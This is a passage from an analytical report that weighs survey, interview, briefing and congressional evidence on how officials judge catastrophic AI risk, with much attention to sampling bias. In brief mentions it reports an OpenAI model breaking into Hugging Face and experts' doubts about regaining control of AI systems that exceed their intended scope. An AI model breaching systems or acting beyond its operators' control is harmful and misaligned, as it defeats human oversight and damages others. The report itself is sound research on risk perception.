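In a random sample of 25 people, a result of 52% would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The margin would be about 15 points for 42 people and about 13 for 56. The real uncertainty is larger because the institute did not choose its respondents at random.

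Some respondents also had trouble with probabilities. Respondents had to give the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AGI, and still more advanced systems, would arrive. These years should rise in order, but 17 people gave them in an order that made no sense, and two more gave them exactly backwards, probably because they misread the labels. About one respondent in six made such an error, so the survey's exact probabilities are less reliable than its broad pattern.

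### Biological weapons

Twenty-five people answered the section on biological and chemical weapons, most of them specialists in the field. A third said AI already meaningfully increases the risk that someone develops a biological weapon, and another 37% expected it to do so within two or three years. 12%, or about three people, thought this was unlikely ever to happen. Just over half thought AI was lowering the barriers to attack faster than it was improving defences, and 24% thought the two were roughly in balance.

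In their written answers, the respondents largely agreed that AI can help design pathogens, but disagreed about how much this matters. Many thought that growing, storing and effectively spreading a pathogen were far harder than designing it. The laboratory trial with novices gives this view some support, though it did not test trained scientists or newer models.

Security practitioners may be more worried here than the scientists who know the subject best. Melissa Hopkins, an adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, said at the launch event that she was surprised by how far the respondents agreed, because she had found less agreement among people who build AI models for biology or have laboratory experience. But in the remarks Mauro records, she also said that 70% of respondents thought AI already increased the risk. The correct figure was 33%, and 70% was the total once those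 who expected an increase in the next two or three years were included, so the respondents agreed less than she thought.

Respondents also chose the one use of AI they thought would do most to reduce biological and chemical threats. Pathogen surveillance and early warning came first with 36%, and 20% chose screening orders for synthetic DNA. An official who chose surveillance might still support a law requiring such screening, even if they don't think AI should do it.

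Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report no estimates of how likely an engineered pandemic is or how many people it would kill. So their results can't show whether officials' estimates are lower than the biosecurity experts' 0.3% a year for a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The sample is also poorly suited to that question. Among respondents with government experience, 47% had served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 33% in the Executive Office of the President. The survey's list of departments has no separate entry for public health, though health officials would have to manage much of the response to a pandemic.

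### AI agents in cyberspace

Of the 42 people who answered the cybersecurity section in the first half of 2026, 92% thought that agentic systems could autonomously find software vulnerabilities faster than human experts, and 82% thought that such systems could match experts on specific tasks. A majority expected attackers to benefit more than defenders, although 88% expected AI to bring significant or transformational gains in defence. These views are compatible because defences can improve and still fall behind if attacks improve faster.

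None of the 42 people who answered was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that went beyond its intended scope in cyberspace. About 28% were somewhat confident, and 26% were not confident or thought it might be impossible. The most common answer, from 48%, was that it depends entirely on how the system is built and deployed. The survey report's discussion of its main findings cites the 26% and the 48% as evidence that respondents lacked confidence, without mentioning the sample size. But the 48% could also include people who think a carefully built system would be easy to stop.

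In this group, 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems acquired such abilities. Large majorities thought that agents already had several of them, so the group evidently believed that governments were late.

The fieldwork ended on 15 July, just before the public learned that an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI published its account on 21 July. Respondents therefore had no public reports of the breach when they answered, though the survey report could give a different impression because it discusses this and later incidents alongside its findings. News of the breach might not have changed the cybersecurity group's views very much, because people who already think an agent can find vulnerabilities by itself should be less surprised when one exploits them. Respondents who knew less about hacking might have had more reason to revise their estimates.

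The survey opened before the breach, soon after Anthropic, another AI developer, revealed its powerful Claude Mythos model, and further releases followed while people were still answering. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that respondents' views may have depended partly on which week they completed the survey.

### Who answered, and who paid

Respondents who had served in government had a median of ten years of service, and they included former under secretaries and retired generals. At the launch event, Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, who co-wrote the survey, said her organization had previously found such people very difficult to reach.

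The respondents also know AI unusually well. Of the 111, 93% had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with the risks and opportunities of AI as part of their jobs. The survey would not detect if policymakers less familiar with AI underestimate the risk, such as a treasury official who decides on a biosecurity budget or a senator who rarely thinks about AI.

The results also don't separate serving officials from former ones. The 87% with government experience includes both, and only about 16 people had worked in or for Congress. Former officials may be useful to survey because they can speak more freely and some will return to government. But they may also have joined think tanks or AI companies since leaving, and their views may have changed as a result. Serving officials have to defend a budget and answer to a minister or president, which could affect what they are willing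 to believe as well as what they say.

The institute invited 350 people, of whom 111 responded and 239 did not. If 44 of the respondents (40%) put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or more, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 13%, if no nonrespondents agreed, to 81%, if all of them did. Both extremes are very unlikely, but the range is so wide that the 40% figure is a poor guide to the views of even the people invited. People with a strong interest in AI risk were probably more willing to spend 50 minutes on the subject, so the true share is more likely to be below 40% than above it.

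A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not reduce bias if the same kinds of people keep accepting the invitation. The foreword nonetheless presents the number of respondents as protection against bias in either direction. The institute also asked participants to suggest others, which may have brought in more people who think alike.

The Future of Life Institute, which supported the survey as a partner, is an advocacy group with a position on these questions. In October 2025 it organized a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. The authors say that they alone are responsible for the analysis, but a sponsor can still affect a survey if it influences the choice of topics or if people who distrust it decline to take part.

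However, several results would disappoint an advocate of strict controls, which suggests that the sponsorship did not simply produce the answers the group wanted. Asked to choose between speed and safety in AI development, 38% of respondents preferred a balance, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Of the ways to reduce catastrophic risk, they had the least confidence in international coordination. But 61% supported arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% wanted developers to prioritize highly autonomous, general-purpose systems.

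### What practitioners think of their colleagues

The survey's strongest support for the claim that officials underestimate AI is in its written answers, where respondents almost unanimously criticized the security community. One wrote, "We are fighting the war of 2023 still."

But the question asked respondents to describe the most significant gap in the national security community's understanding of AI. Those who thought their colleagues understood AI well had no gap to describe and could skip the question, since all written questions were optional. Such a question would probably draw near-unanimous criticism even if opinion in the wider community were divided.

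The gaps respondents described also differ in what they imply about risk. Some said officials fail to see how quickly AI is improving. Others complained that officials lack technical expertise, depend on companies for information and cannot tell real ability from marketing. An official who believes too much of the marketing may overestimate AI's abilities, including its ability to cause harm. Still others thought current models were too unreliable for security work, and one said leaders had focused so much on risk that they held back innovation.

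These respondents were also specialists in AI, and specialists in any field tend to think that others neglect it. A cyber expert or an epidemiologist in the same department might say the same about their own subject. The AI specialists could well be right about their colleagues, whom they have seen at work. But measuring the gap would require asking officials who don't work on AI the same questions about probability and comparing the answers.

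Practitioners also tend to worry most about people using AI as a weapon. When they ranked AI threats to American security, 72% put deliberate misuse by adversaries, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, among their top three. Automated disinformation came next at 51%. Only 39% included the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI, the option closest to loss of control. A government that shared these priorities might prepare fairly well for AI-assisted attacks but poorly for AI systems that act against their own operators.

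### Policy professionals in America and Europe

Povaddo (2026) provides a rare comparison of policy professionals in the United States and the European Union. The firm surveyed 151 in the US and 150 in the EU online from 6 to 18 January 2026. It paid for the survey itself and drew the respondents from its own panel of more than 10,000 leaders in business and public policy.

Among the Americans, 41% said that AI poses an existential threat to humanity, compared with 29% of the Europeans. If both samples were random, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would be about 1 to 23 percentage points, so the Americans would probably be more worried, but perhaps only slightly. Povaddo suggests that Europeans may feel safer because the EU already has a comprehensive AI law. A small difference in the kinds of professionals who joined the panel could also account for much of the gap.

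The public summary of Povaddo's survey doesn't quote the question. Someone could agree that AI is an existential threat because they think extinction is likely within a decade, or because they think it has a 0.5% chance of happening this century and regard that as far too high. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, more than half of the American practitioners put the chance of extinction from AI within 50 years below 1%, but many of them might still have called AI an existential threat if Povaddo had asked them.

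Povaddo's president, William Stewart, described the respondents as people who work inside the policy process, "not activists or everyday citizens". But the sample includes advocates, and Povaddo gives no separate results for lawmakers or their staff, so the 41% could mostly reflect the views of people who try to influence governments.

The same respondents agreed much more about nearer dangers. Among the Americans, 87% thought an AI-driven misinformation crisis was likely within one or two years, as did 82% of the Europeans. More regulation was supported by 92% of the Americans and 70% of the Europeans. More than twice as many Americans wanted more regulation as saw an existential threat, so most of those who wanted it must have had other reasons. A politician could respond to this demand with laws on jobs, elections and misinformation, and do almost nothing about catastrophic risk.

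### Elected officials in 2022 and 2023

Older surveys of elected politicians have better samples but contain less about catastrophes. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) used random samples, drawn by the non-profit CivicPulse, of elected officials in American counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents. CivicPulse received 524 complete responses in spring 2022 and 504 a year later, and ChatGPT was released between the two waves.

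Support for government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74% over that year, with increases from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats. Officials also became more pessimistic about the overall effect of AI up to 2100. In 2022, 37% expected it to be good and 35% expected it to be bad. A year later, 22% expected it to be good and 55% expected it to be bad.

These changes are far too large to be sampling error. They suggest that officials can revise their views quickly once a new technology becomes visible, although the study cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of other events that year. CivicPulse also surveyed different officials each time, so the results don't show which individuals changed their minds.

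The survey question that came closest to global catastrophe was about war between great powers. Across both waves, 56% expected AI to make such a war more likely between 2025 and 2050, and 24% said they did not know. Each respondent saw only some of the questions in the set, so these percentages come from roughly 750 people. They show which way officials expected AI to move the risk, but not how likely they thought such a war was.

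Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations about most of AI's effects but disagreed more about what the government should do. A Republican official might have been as worried as a Democrat and still have opposed a new federal rule, perhaps because they disliked regulation in general. Judging officials' beliefs by their support for regulation would therefore have wrongly suggested that Republicans saw much less danger.

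Just over half of these officials did not feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 57% thought it unlikely that their local government would have to make any in the next few years. Local politicians can influence state laws, but they don't run intelligence agencies or negotiate treaties, so their views are a poor substitute for those of national leaders.

A small survey of British legislators found even less confidence. YouGov questioned 108 members of Parliament, about one in six of the House of Commons, online between 3 and 31 May 2023 for the organization Appraise. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44% were optimistic about AI, but only 23% felt they understood what it meant for citizens and society. The published summary mentions questions about jobs, fairness, disinformation and the speed of development, but gives no result on catastrophic risk.

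YouGov's sample was representative of the House at the time, which makes it better evidence about legislators than either of the 2026 surveys. But it is badly out of date, because a general election in 2024 replaced many of those MPs and AI systems have improved greatly since then. The finding that three-quarters of MPs did not feel that they understood AI's implications is still useful. Many of them probably had no considered view of its worst risks, so it would be misleading to say that they underestimated those risks.

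### Officials and the public

If officials were complacent, one might expect them to be noticeably less worried than the public. Recent American polls show great public concern, but none uses quite the same question as a survey of officials.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults for the news organization Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of this and 26% a moderate risk. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival.

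| Group | Date | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy professionals | January 2026 | AI as an existential threat to humanity | 41% agreed |
| EU policy professionals | January 2026 | AI as an existential threat to humanity | 29% agreed |
| US security practitioners | April to July 2026 | Chance of extinction from AI within 50 years | More than half said below 1% |
| US public (Politico) | September 2026 | Risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
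| US public (Quinnipiac) | September 2026 | Concern about a threat to human survival | 73% concerned |

The comparison between the American public and American professionals depends on which answers one counts. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* follows Politico in adding up all three levels of risk, which makes the public look much more worried than the professionals in Povaddo's survey, at 63% to 41%. Without the people who saw only a moderate risk, the public total falls to 37%, slightly below the professionals' figure. It is unclear which total is more comparable, because Povaddo's respondents did not grade the threat.

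The gap between the public and the security practitioners is harder to dismiss. Even if "almost certainly" means only 90%, the 17% of the public who chose it would alone bring the average public estimate to at least 15%. Most practitioners gave less than 1%. Part of the gap may be due to the time frame, since the practitioners considered only the next 50 years. The public is also not used to estimating the probability of such events, and the format of the question can change people's answers enormously. Those who chose "almost certainly" may have been expressing strong alarm more than a belief that humanity has at most a 10% chance of survival.

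Hatz and colleagues cite an earlier study that found a similar pattern, with American voters rating large-scale risks from AI as both more likely and more harmful than AI experts did. So a gap between officials and the public does not by itself show that officials are complacent. Officials' views may have moved closer to those of experts as they learned more about the subject, or they may overlook some of the same things experts do.

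The groups agree more closely about which dangers matter most and about regulation. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans worry much more about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humanity. The security practitioners also ranked deliberate misuse well above the surrender of control to AI. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of the public supported independent safety standards for AI companies, close to the 92% of American professionals who wanted more regulation in Povaddo's survey.

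Views may differ more on how fast to proceed. In the Politico poll, 48% favoured pausing the development of more advanced models and 31% favoured continuing. The practitioners split almost evenly between safety and speed, but their survey also offered a balanced option, which more of them chose than either side. Some who chose it might have supported a pause if the only alternative had been to continue.

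Timing complicates all of these comparisons. The surveys of professionals and practitioners took place before the Hugging Face breach became public in July, while the polls of the public came out in September. Politico's poll also coincided with widely reported warnings from current and former Anthropic employees that AI could kill everyone. Officials might have sounded as alarmed as the public if they had been surveyed in September. The 18-point rise in local politicians' support for regulation in the year of ChatGPT's release suggests that at least some of them would have.

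## Interviews, private briefings and crisis exercises

In interviews, officials can explain in their own words why they do or don't act on a risk, including reasons a questionnaire's designers didn't think to ask about. Private briefings show how politicians react when someone makes the case to them, and in crisis exercises leaders imagine that the disaster has already begun. These methods reach few people, most of whom were already willing to discuss the subject.

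### Doubts about the safeguards

Nathan and Hyams, who study politics at the University of Warwick, interviewed their sixteen participants from late 2019 through 2020. They began with trusted contacts and relevant organizations, then asked for introductions. Some participants worked for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and the rest came from civil society and companies. All had roles in AI or biotechnology policy, though not all worked directly on catastrophic threats. Recruiting through contacts gave them access to some very senior people but may have favoured people who think alike.

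The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Nathan and Hyams asked about the dangers of technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well existing governance dealt with them, and what hindered improvement. They labelled passages in the transcripts, adjusted the labels as they read, and grouped them into four themes: scepticism, realism, influence and governance outside government. For example, they labelled remarks about disasters prompting reform "reactiveness" and placed that label under scepticism. Other researchers might have grouped the same remarks differently.

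Nathan and Hyams use "scepticism" to mean doubt that existing safeguards would work, not doubt about the risks. In early 2020, a United Nations health security specialist said of pandemics, "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". An author of AI policy was unsure how the world would respond if AI rapidly developed dangerous abilities. In late 2019, shortly before Covid-19 began to spread, a senior government adviser feared that countries would take pandemic preparedness seriously only after a disaster, just as the United States had changed its view of terrorism after 11 September 2001.

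The interviewees expected the safeguards to fail, which suggests that they didn't take the risks too lightly. But they could still have thought a catastrophe unlikely. Suppose one official sees a 2% chance of a dangerous AI crisis and a 90% chance that the safeguards would then fail, while another sees chances of 20% and 15%. The first official has much less faith in the safeguards but puts the overall risk at 1.8%, compared with 3% for the second. Nathan and Hyams report no probabilities, so nobody can compare their interviewees' beliefs with expert forecasts.

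Under "realism", the interviewees mostly attributed weak governance to incentives. An epidemiologist who had advised governments said that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because emergencies look like unpredictable exceptions. An international civil servant said that the World Bank and the World Health Organization have little incentive to look at risk, since their staff respond to member states' mandates, the daily news and rivals for their budgets. The health security specialist said that voters expect their government to look after its own citizens first, whatever countries have agreed.

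Nathan and Hyams list no new individual-level obstacles. Interviewees might have mentioned officials' mistaken beliefs more if these were the main problem, though people in this field may find it easier to blame institutions than colleagues. One of the interviewees' stories also involves an individual obstacle, a member of Congress who neither cared about catastrophic risk nor understood it.

The interviewees were more hopeful about influence. One thought that a short conversation with someone who later helps to invest billions of dollars might be the most important thing they ever did, and said it is much easier to make a difference before politicians have taken sides. Those who dealt with specific problems daily tended to turn quickly from the threat to what they could do about it. Early in the Covid-19 crisis, for example, someone who worked on UK research policy answered a question about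 future technology, then moved on to the need for a small, flexible operation with a direct link to central government. Officials who change the subject like this may prefer to talk about problems they can solve, even if they seem uninterested in catastrophe.

Several interviewees also expected more from codes of conduct, research funders and investors than from governments. One NGO director warned that rules in one country might just drive businesses elsewhere. New public bodies, such as a commissioner for future generations, did not come up naturally in the interviews.

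The interviews predate ChatGPT and today's AI agents, so they are better evidence of lasting obstacles, such as unstable budgets, than of what officials now think of AI.

### ControlAI's briefings in Britain

ControlAI is a campaign group that wants governments to prohibit superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. García Martínez's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes the meetings she held for the group between September 2024 and February 2026. She gave 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians and 14 to staff only. The sample was 42% members of the House of Commons, 35% members of the House of Lords, and 22% members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. It therefore included fewer than 60 MPs, less than a tenth of the Commons.

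García Martínez (2025), in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians in the first 70 or so briefings were only somewhat familiar with AI beforehand, mostly through occasional use of chatbots. This is her impression, not a test result. Her estimate fits YouGov's 2023 finding that only 23% of MPs felt they understood what AI meant for society.

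Some of the people García Martínez met gave specific reasons for discounting the danger. One parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any system that posed unacceptable risks. A staffer thought ChatGPT was good only for chicken recipes, and that even those were bad. Others suspected that technology executives exaggerate the danger to attract investment. The first two remarks are some of the most direct evidence that certain people in politics underestimate AI for poor reasons, since boards do fail and a bad recipe is little guide to future systems. But she recorded such remarks as obstacles for campaigners to overcome, so she may have paid less attention to stronger objections.

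ControlAI asked the parliamentarians to sign a public statement. About one in three of those in the early briefings did so, and the statement had more than 100 signatories by February 2026. lgonza, who co-wrote an assessment of the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 125 by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, which means about 7% of MPs had signed.

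There had been more than 160 meetings by then. Among parliamentarians who did not already support the campaign before their meeting, 48.5% signed, which implies roughly 80 signatures from the meetings. The other 45 or so parliamentarians apparently signed by email or before their briefing began, so their signatures are weak evidence of what the briefing achieved. The total number of signatures was therefore about three-quarters of the number of meetings, but this does not mean that three-quarters of those who heard the case agreed with it.

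The statement's wording also limits what a signature shows about a parliamentarian's views. It begins with the fact that Nobel laureates, scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. A parliamentarian can accept that these people said so without agreeing with them. Signatories also endorse the claim that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and call on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation. The statement gives no probability or date, so a parliamentarian who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could sign it, as could one who mainly wants the government to keep its word. It also doesn't mention the prohibition that ControlAI wants.

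### How far to trust the campaign's account

The assessment by lgonza and a co-author is not independent of ControlAI. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which collaborates with ControlAI and whose founders include ControlAI staff. ControlAI also supplied some of the data and commented on a draft. The assessment discloses these ties and invites criticism, but it also recommends that donors give ControlAI more money.

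They compared ControlAI's campaign with eight others and placed it at or near the top for speed of recruitment. The ranking depends partly on their start date of December 2024, since García Martínez says the briefings began that September. Over the longer period, ControlAI gained about 75 parliamentarians a year, still well above the 45 a year for Zero Hour, a climate campaign that they consider its closest equivalent. Among MPs alone, ControlAI was much slower than the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on membership of the European Union. The People's Pledge signed up 87 MPs in about a year, while ControlAI signed up fewer than 50 in a longer time. However, the People's Pledge had an easier start, since 61% of the public already supported a referendum. How fast a campaign recruits politicians also depends on its skill and what it asks for, as well as on their beliefs.

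Self-selection is harder to correct for. García Martínez first approached parliamentarians with an interest in AI, then wrote to many others and followed up persistently. She does not say how many turned her down. Later, supporters introduced her to colleagues, probably choosing those likely to be sympathetic. If the early rate of one in three and the later overall rate of 48.5% count signatures in the same way, about three in five of the parliamentarians in the later meetings signed. The introductions, better explanations and worrying news about AI may each have contributed to the increase.

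García Martínez notes that politicians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time, so she judges success by whether they sign, introduce colleagues or offer to host events. A public signature is better evidence than a compliment, but some people may sign to please a colleague or constituent, and others who share the concern may refuse because they fear the publicity.

The briefings also presented only one side of the argument. Many politicians endorsed a strongly worded statement after a 45-minute meeting, which suggests that they had no firm view beforehand. A skilled speaker for the other side might have persuaded some of them of the opposite, and several MPs and staffers said that technology companies often lobbied them about AI's benefits. The campaign is therefore good evidence that many parliamentarians had not thought about the risk, but weaker evidence that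 their considered estimates were too low.

It is also weak evidence about the ministers who decide British policy. lgonza and a co-author found records of at least 530 meetings on AI between ministers and the industry or its supporters from the last quarter of 2024 to the end of 2025. ControlAI had about one meeting with ministers in that period. Ministers evidently spent a lot of time on AI, but the records don't show how much of it they spent on catastrophic risk.

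ControlAI's US figures need similar care. It says it has briefed over 100 "members of Congress and staff". According to the assessment, only 18 of the people ControlAI had met by spring 2026 were members, and the rest of the total came from meetings with staff in more than 90 offices.

A congressional subcommittee's roundtable in April 2026 is a partial check because it was not a campaigner's briefing. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Min, 2026) reports that the discussion turned to existential fears as each member spoke. But members also worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, pornographic images of real people, and AI that might stop the American military from using lethal force. Legislators who say privately that AI frightens them may therefore have quite different dangers in mind.

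### An imagined pandemic in Munich

For biology, the best evidence of this kind comes from a February 2025 exercise in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a Washington non-profit, and the Munich Security Conference asked 14 senior figures to work through an imagined attack. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey et al., 2025) describes the scenario. An extremist group that includes trained virologists poses as a biotechnology start-up, engineers a virus with the help of AI design tools and releases it. By mid-July 2026 there are about 55,000 cases in 13 countries. Four weeks later there are more than 360,000, and investigators have identified the group. After another year, 60 million people are dead, which is six times the common threshold for a global catastrophe but less than 1% of humanity.

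The participants found the scenario plausible, and none favoured waiting to see how the risk develops. Several called it a typical example of an event that security professionals take seriously despite its assumed low probability. The group broadly agreed that only technically sophisticated groups could currently create or modify such a virus. Some expected AI to soon enable less skilled people to do this, while others stressed that attackers would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

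They agreed less about what to do. The most popular measure was vetting users of the most powerful biological design tools. Most participants wanted to reject controls on the tools' training data, or explore such controls only in very limited cases, because so much of the data is already public. They were sharply divided over punishments, and several thought codes of conduct could become "security theater".

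The participants came to these conclusions after the organizers had told them that the attack succeeded and that AI had helped. The organizers also made the attack so deadly by assuming that nobody had any immunity and that 10% of cases would lead to respiratory failure. Severance and colleagues don't report anyone estimating the probability of such an attack before or after the exercise, so the exercise can't show whether the participants had underestimated the risk or whether the experience changed their minds. Imagining a disaster in such detail could also make it seem more likely than it is.

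NTI designed its 2020 exercise in Munich to identify gaps in the world's defences, and it stated the same aim for its 2022 exercise. Participants were therefore unlikely to find the defences adequate.

Judging by the list of affiliations, only one of the 14, the director of a German military institute of microbiology, had a current post in government or the armed forces. Several others had held senior government posts. Two came from Twist Bioscience, a company that makes synthetic DNA, and one was a former president of NTI. The exercise is therefore evidence about policy elites with an interest in the subject. It doesn't show how a finance minister would react on first hearing about such an attack.

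### A more cautious discussion in Washington

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarizes a roundtable that reached more guarded conclusions. More than 50 experts met in Washington in June 2025, including staff from two congressional offices and officials from a national commission on biotechnology. They discussed the risks in general and did not act out a scenario. The Future of Life Institute, which also supported the survey of American security practitioners, paid for the event.

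Participants broadly agreed that AI was changing biological risk, both by helping less skilled people and by extending what experts can do. But the Federation of American Scientists concludes that many of the most serious possibilities remain speculative. It warns policymakers against assuming either that an AI system's impressive answers will work in a laboratory or that the practical obstacles holding attackers back today will always do so.

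Participants thought the main limit on good policy was a lack of current evidence. One pointed out that the research shaping policy in 2025 had come out in 2024 and used models created in 2022. Even a careful official who relied on it would have known little about the latest systems, and so could have underestimated what AI can do. However, newer evidence doesn't always raise estimates of AI's abilities. The later laboratory trial with novices used models from mid-2025 and still found no significant benefit.

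Most participants were nevertheless confident that governments could reduce the risk immediately, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and improving their ability to detect outbreaks. But BioWatch, an American programme that monitors city air for biological agents, has often raised false alarms over harmless natural microbes, which undermined trust in it.

### Time, embarrassment and responsibility

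Lack of time came up in both the interviews and the briefings. According to García Martínez, MPs typically have three to five staff, who often spend most of their time on constituents' problems, and some members of the House of Lords have none. Most of the staff she met wanted to learn more about AI but said they were too busy. People this busy are unlikely to spend 50 minutes on a questionnaire about AI, so surveys are likely to miss them.

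Lack of time is also a convenient excuse. A legislator who thought AI was likely to kill millions would probably find an hour for the subject, so those who say they are too busy may say so partly because they think the risk is low. But politicians can't judge whether a risk deserves an hour until they know something about it. More parliamentarians accepted a briefing from a stranger than García Martínez had expected, which suggests that some had neglected the subject because learning about it took too much effort.

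Fear of looking foolish seems to matter as well. One of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees, who had left government for a non-governmental organization, hoped one day to tell a four-star general about their work on existential risk without seeming like a "doomsday prepper". In Britain, the MPs and staff who first saw ControlAI's statement predicted that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". People did sign, but García Martínez found the first ten signatures the hardest to get, and recruitment became much easier after 40 or 50 people had signed. Some parliamentarians had probably held back because they did not want to sign alone, though others may have followed their colleagues without much thought.

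An anonymous questionnaire should remove much of this embarrassment, so it is a better way to measure belief, but it can also hide one reason officials don't act on their beliefs. If everyone in a department privately worries about engineered pandemics but expects the others to laugh, the department may do nothing.

Questionnaires also reveal little about who is responsible for a problem. Several participants in the Washington roundtable said progress was slow because responsibility was fragmented and nobody championed the subject. In the United States, the departments of defence, health and homeland security have overlapping roles, and a background paper for the roundtable asked whether an AI system that can design DNA should count as a munition, software or a public health issue. Officials in all three departments could say in a survey that they take the risk seriously while each assumes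 that another department is dealing with it.

Individual legislators have a similar difficulty. One British parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." Nathan and Hyams think neglect is easier to correct when it arises almost by accident, because no office is responsible for the subject, than when it results from rivalry between states. When neglect is accidental, reformers don't have to confront anyone powerful who benefits from it.

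## What legislators and national leaders say in public

Interviews, briefings and exercises reach only a small share of officials, but almost every elected politician leaves a public record of speeches, bills and social media posts. Politicians choose their words with voters, donors and party leaders in mind, so this record is better evidence of what they pay attention to than of what they believe. In 2026 three people used the record to tally the views of AI among members of the US Congress. That September, a researcher's resignation from an AI company prompted dozens of members to call for action within days.

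### Three counts of Congress

For a count published in January 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude searched the web for every member's public statements on AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o then scored each member on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried that AI endangers humanity, and how much competition with China drove their views. The author checked the published quotations and some of the scores, and warned that the results were subjective and noisy.

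Claude found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members of Congress, more than a quarter of the total. The author judged that roughly 20 of the others, from both parties, took AGI seriously. But seven of the 21 members the author listed seemed to worry only or mainly that China would reach AGI first.

Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, published a different kind of count in June. She collected members' statements and bills and sorted the members by whether they were critical of AI, positive about it or mixed. She emailed every member to ask whether they agreed. Ten gave her interviews and 38 more sent statements. She classified 256 members, a little under half of Congress, although her party figures (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were critical.

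Mathur's categories cover AI in general, so a senator could count as critical for defending Americans' privacy, or as positive for wanting faster permits for AI infrastructure. The split between the parties is therefore weak evidence that Republicans think a catastrophe is less likely. Among the local officials CivicPulse surveyed in 2022 and 2023, Republicans and Democrats disagreed more about regulation than about what AI would do.

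*Where does Congress stand on x-risk?* (Amram, 2026) gives the highest figures. Amram launched a website that grades members of Congress on their statements about existential risk from AI. He counted 42 senators and 120 House members in the next Congress with an A or B, which he describes as taking catastrophic risk seriously. Claude assigned the initial grades. Amram then checked nearly all the senators and changed a few grades, but checked the House less thoroughly.

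| Count | What it measured | Who did the scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Whether members take AGI seriously | Two AI models, with spot checks by the author | About 20 members; no substantial quotes from 151 |
| NOTUS, June 2026 | General stance on AI | A journalist, who adjusted some labels after members replied | 256 members classified, with a clear party split |
| Amram, November 2026 | Whether members have made statements that take catastrophic risk seriously | Claude, with human checks of most senators and fewer House members | 42 of 100 senators and 120 of 435 House members |

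The January figure of about 20 members and the November figure of 162 measure different things, so they don't show that the number of concerned members grew eightfold in ten months. The January figure is for people who take AGI seriously, including some who mainly want to build it before China does, while the November figure is for people who take catastrophic risk seriously. A senator who warned about AI-assisted bioweapons but never mentioned AGI might be counted in November but not in January. Amram also uses "catastrophic" and "existential" interchangeably.

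The counts also cover different people. Amram graded the Congress elected in November 2026, which has many new members. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) mentions one, William Lawrence of Michigan, who built his campaign on opposition to data centres and called for a pause in AI development. Some of the difference could therefore come from newcomers, and possibly none of it from members who changed their minds.

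It is also unclear how many mistakes the models made. Amram needed to change only a few of the Senate grades, which suggests that Claude graded senators fairly well. It may have done worse with House members, who tend to get less press coverage. The House share is 28%, compared with 42% for the Senate, and it is hard to know how much of that gap reflects thinner records rather than less concern.

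Concern probably did grow in 2026, since members proposed many more measures after September. To measure the growth, researchers could take statements only from members who served throughout, remove the dates, and have the same model score them all with the same instructions. That would be cheap, since the whole January count cost a few hundred dollars.

The counts differ even on which members have been silent. In January, Claude found substantial quotes from roughly 380 members. Five months later, after politicians had had more time to talk about AI, Mathur could classify only 256, presumably because she wanted clearer evidence of a position. A member who appears silent in one count may therefore have said a good deal about AI.

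### A hearing about China

The January count illustrates two members' views with remarks from a single hearing, held on 25 June 2025 by the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. The transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), shows how members talked about losing control of AI well over a year before the subject became front-page news.

Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, played a clip from *The Matrix* in which the last humans fight machines that have escaped their control. He said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether a loss of control in any country could produce an independent AI that the whole world would have to deal with. Her time had run out, so she asked for written answers. The January count included her among the members who take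 AGI seriously, with a note that she had said very little on the subject.

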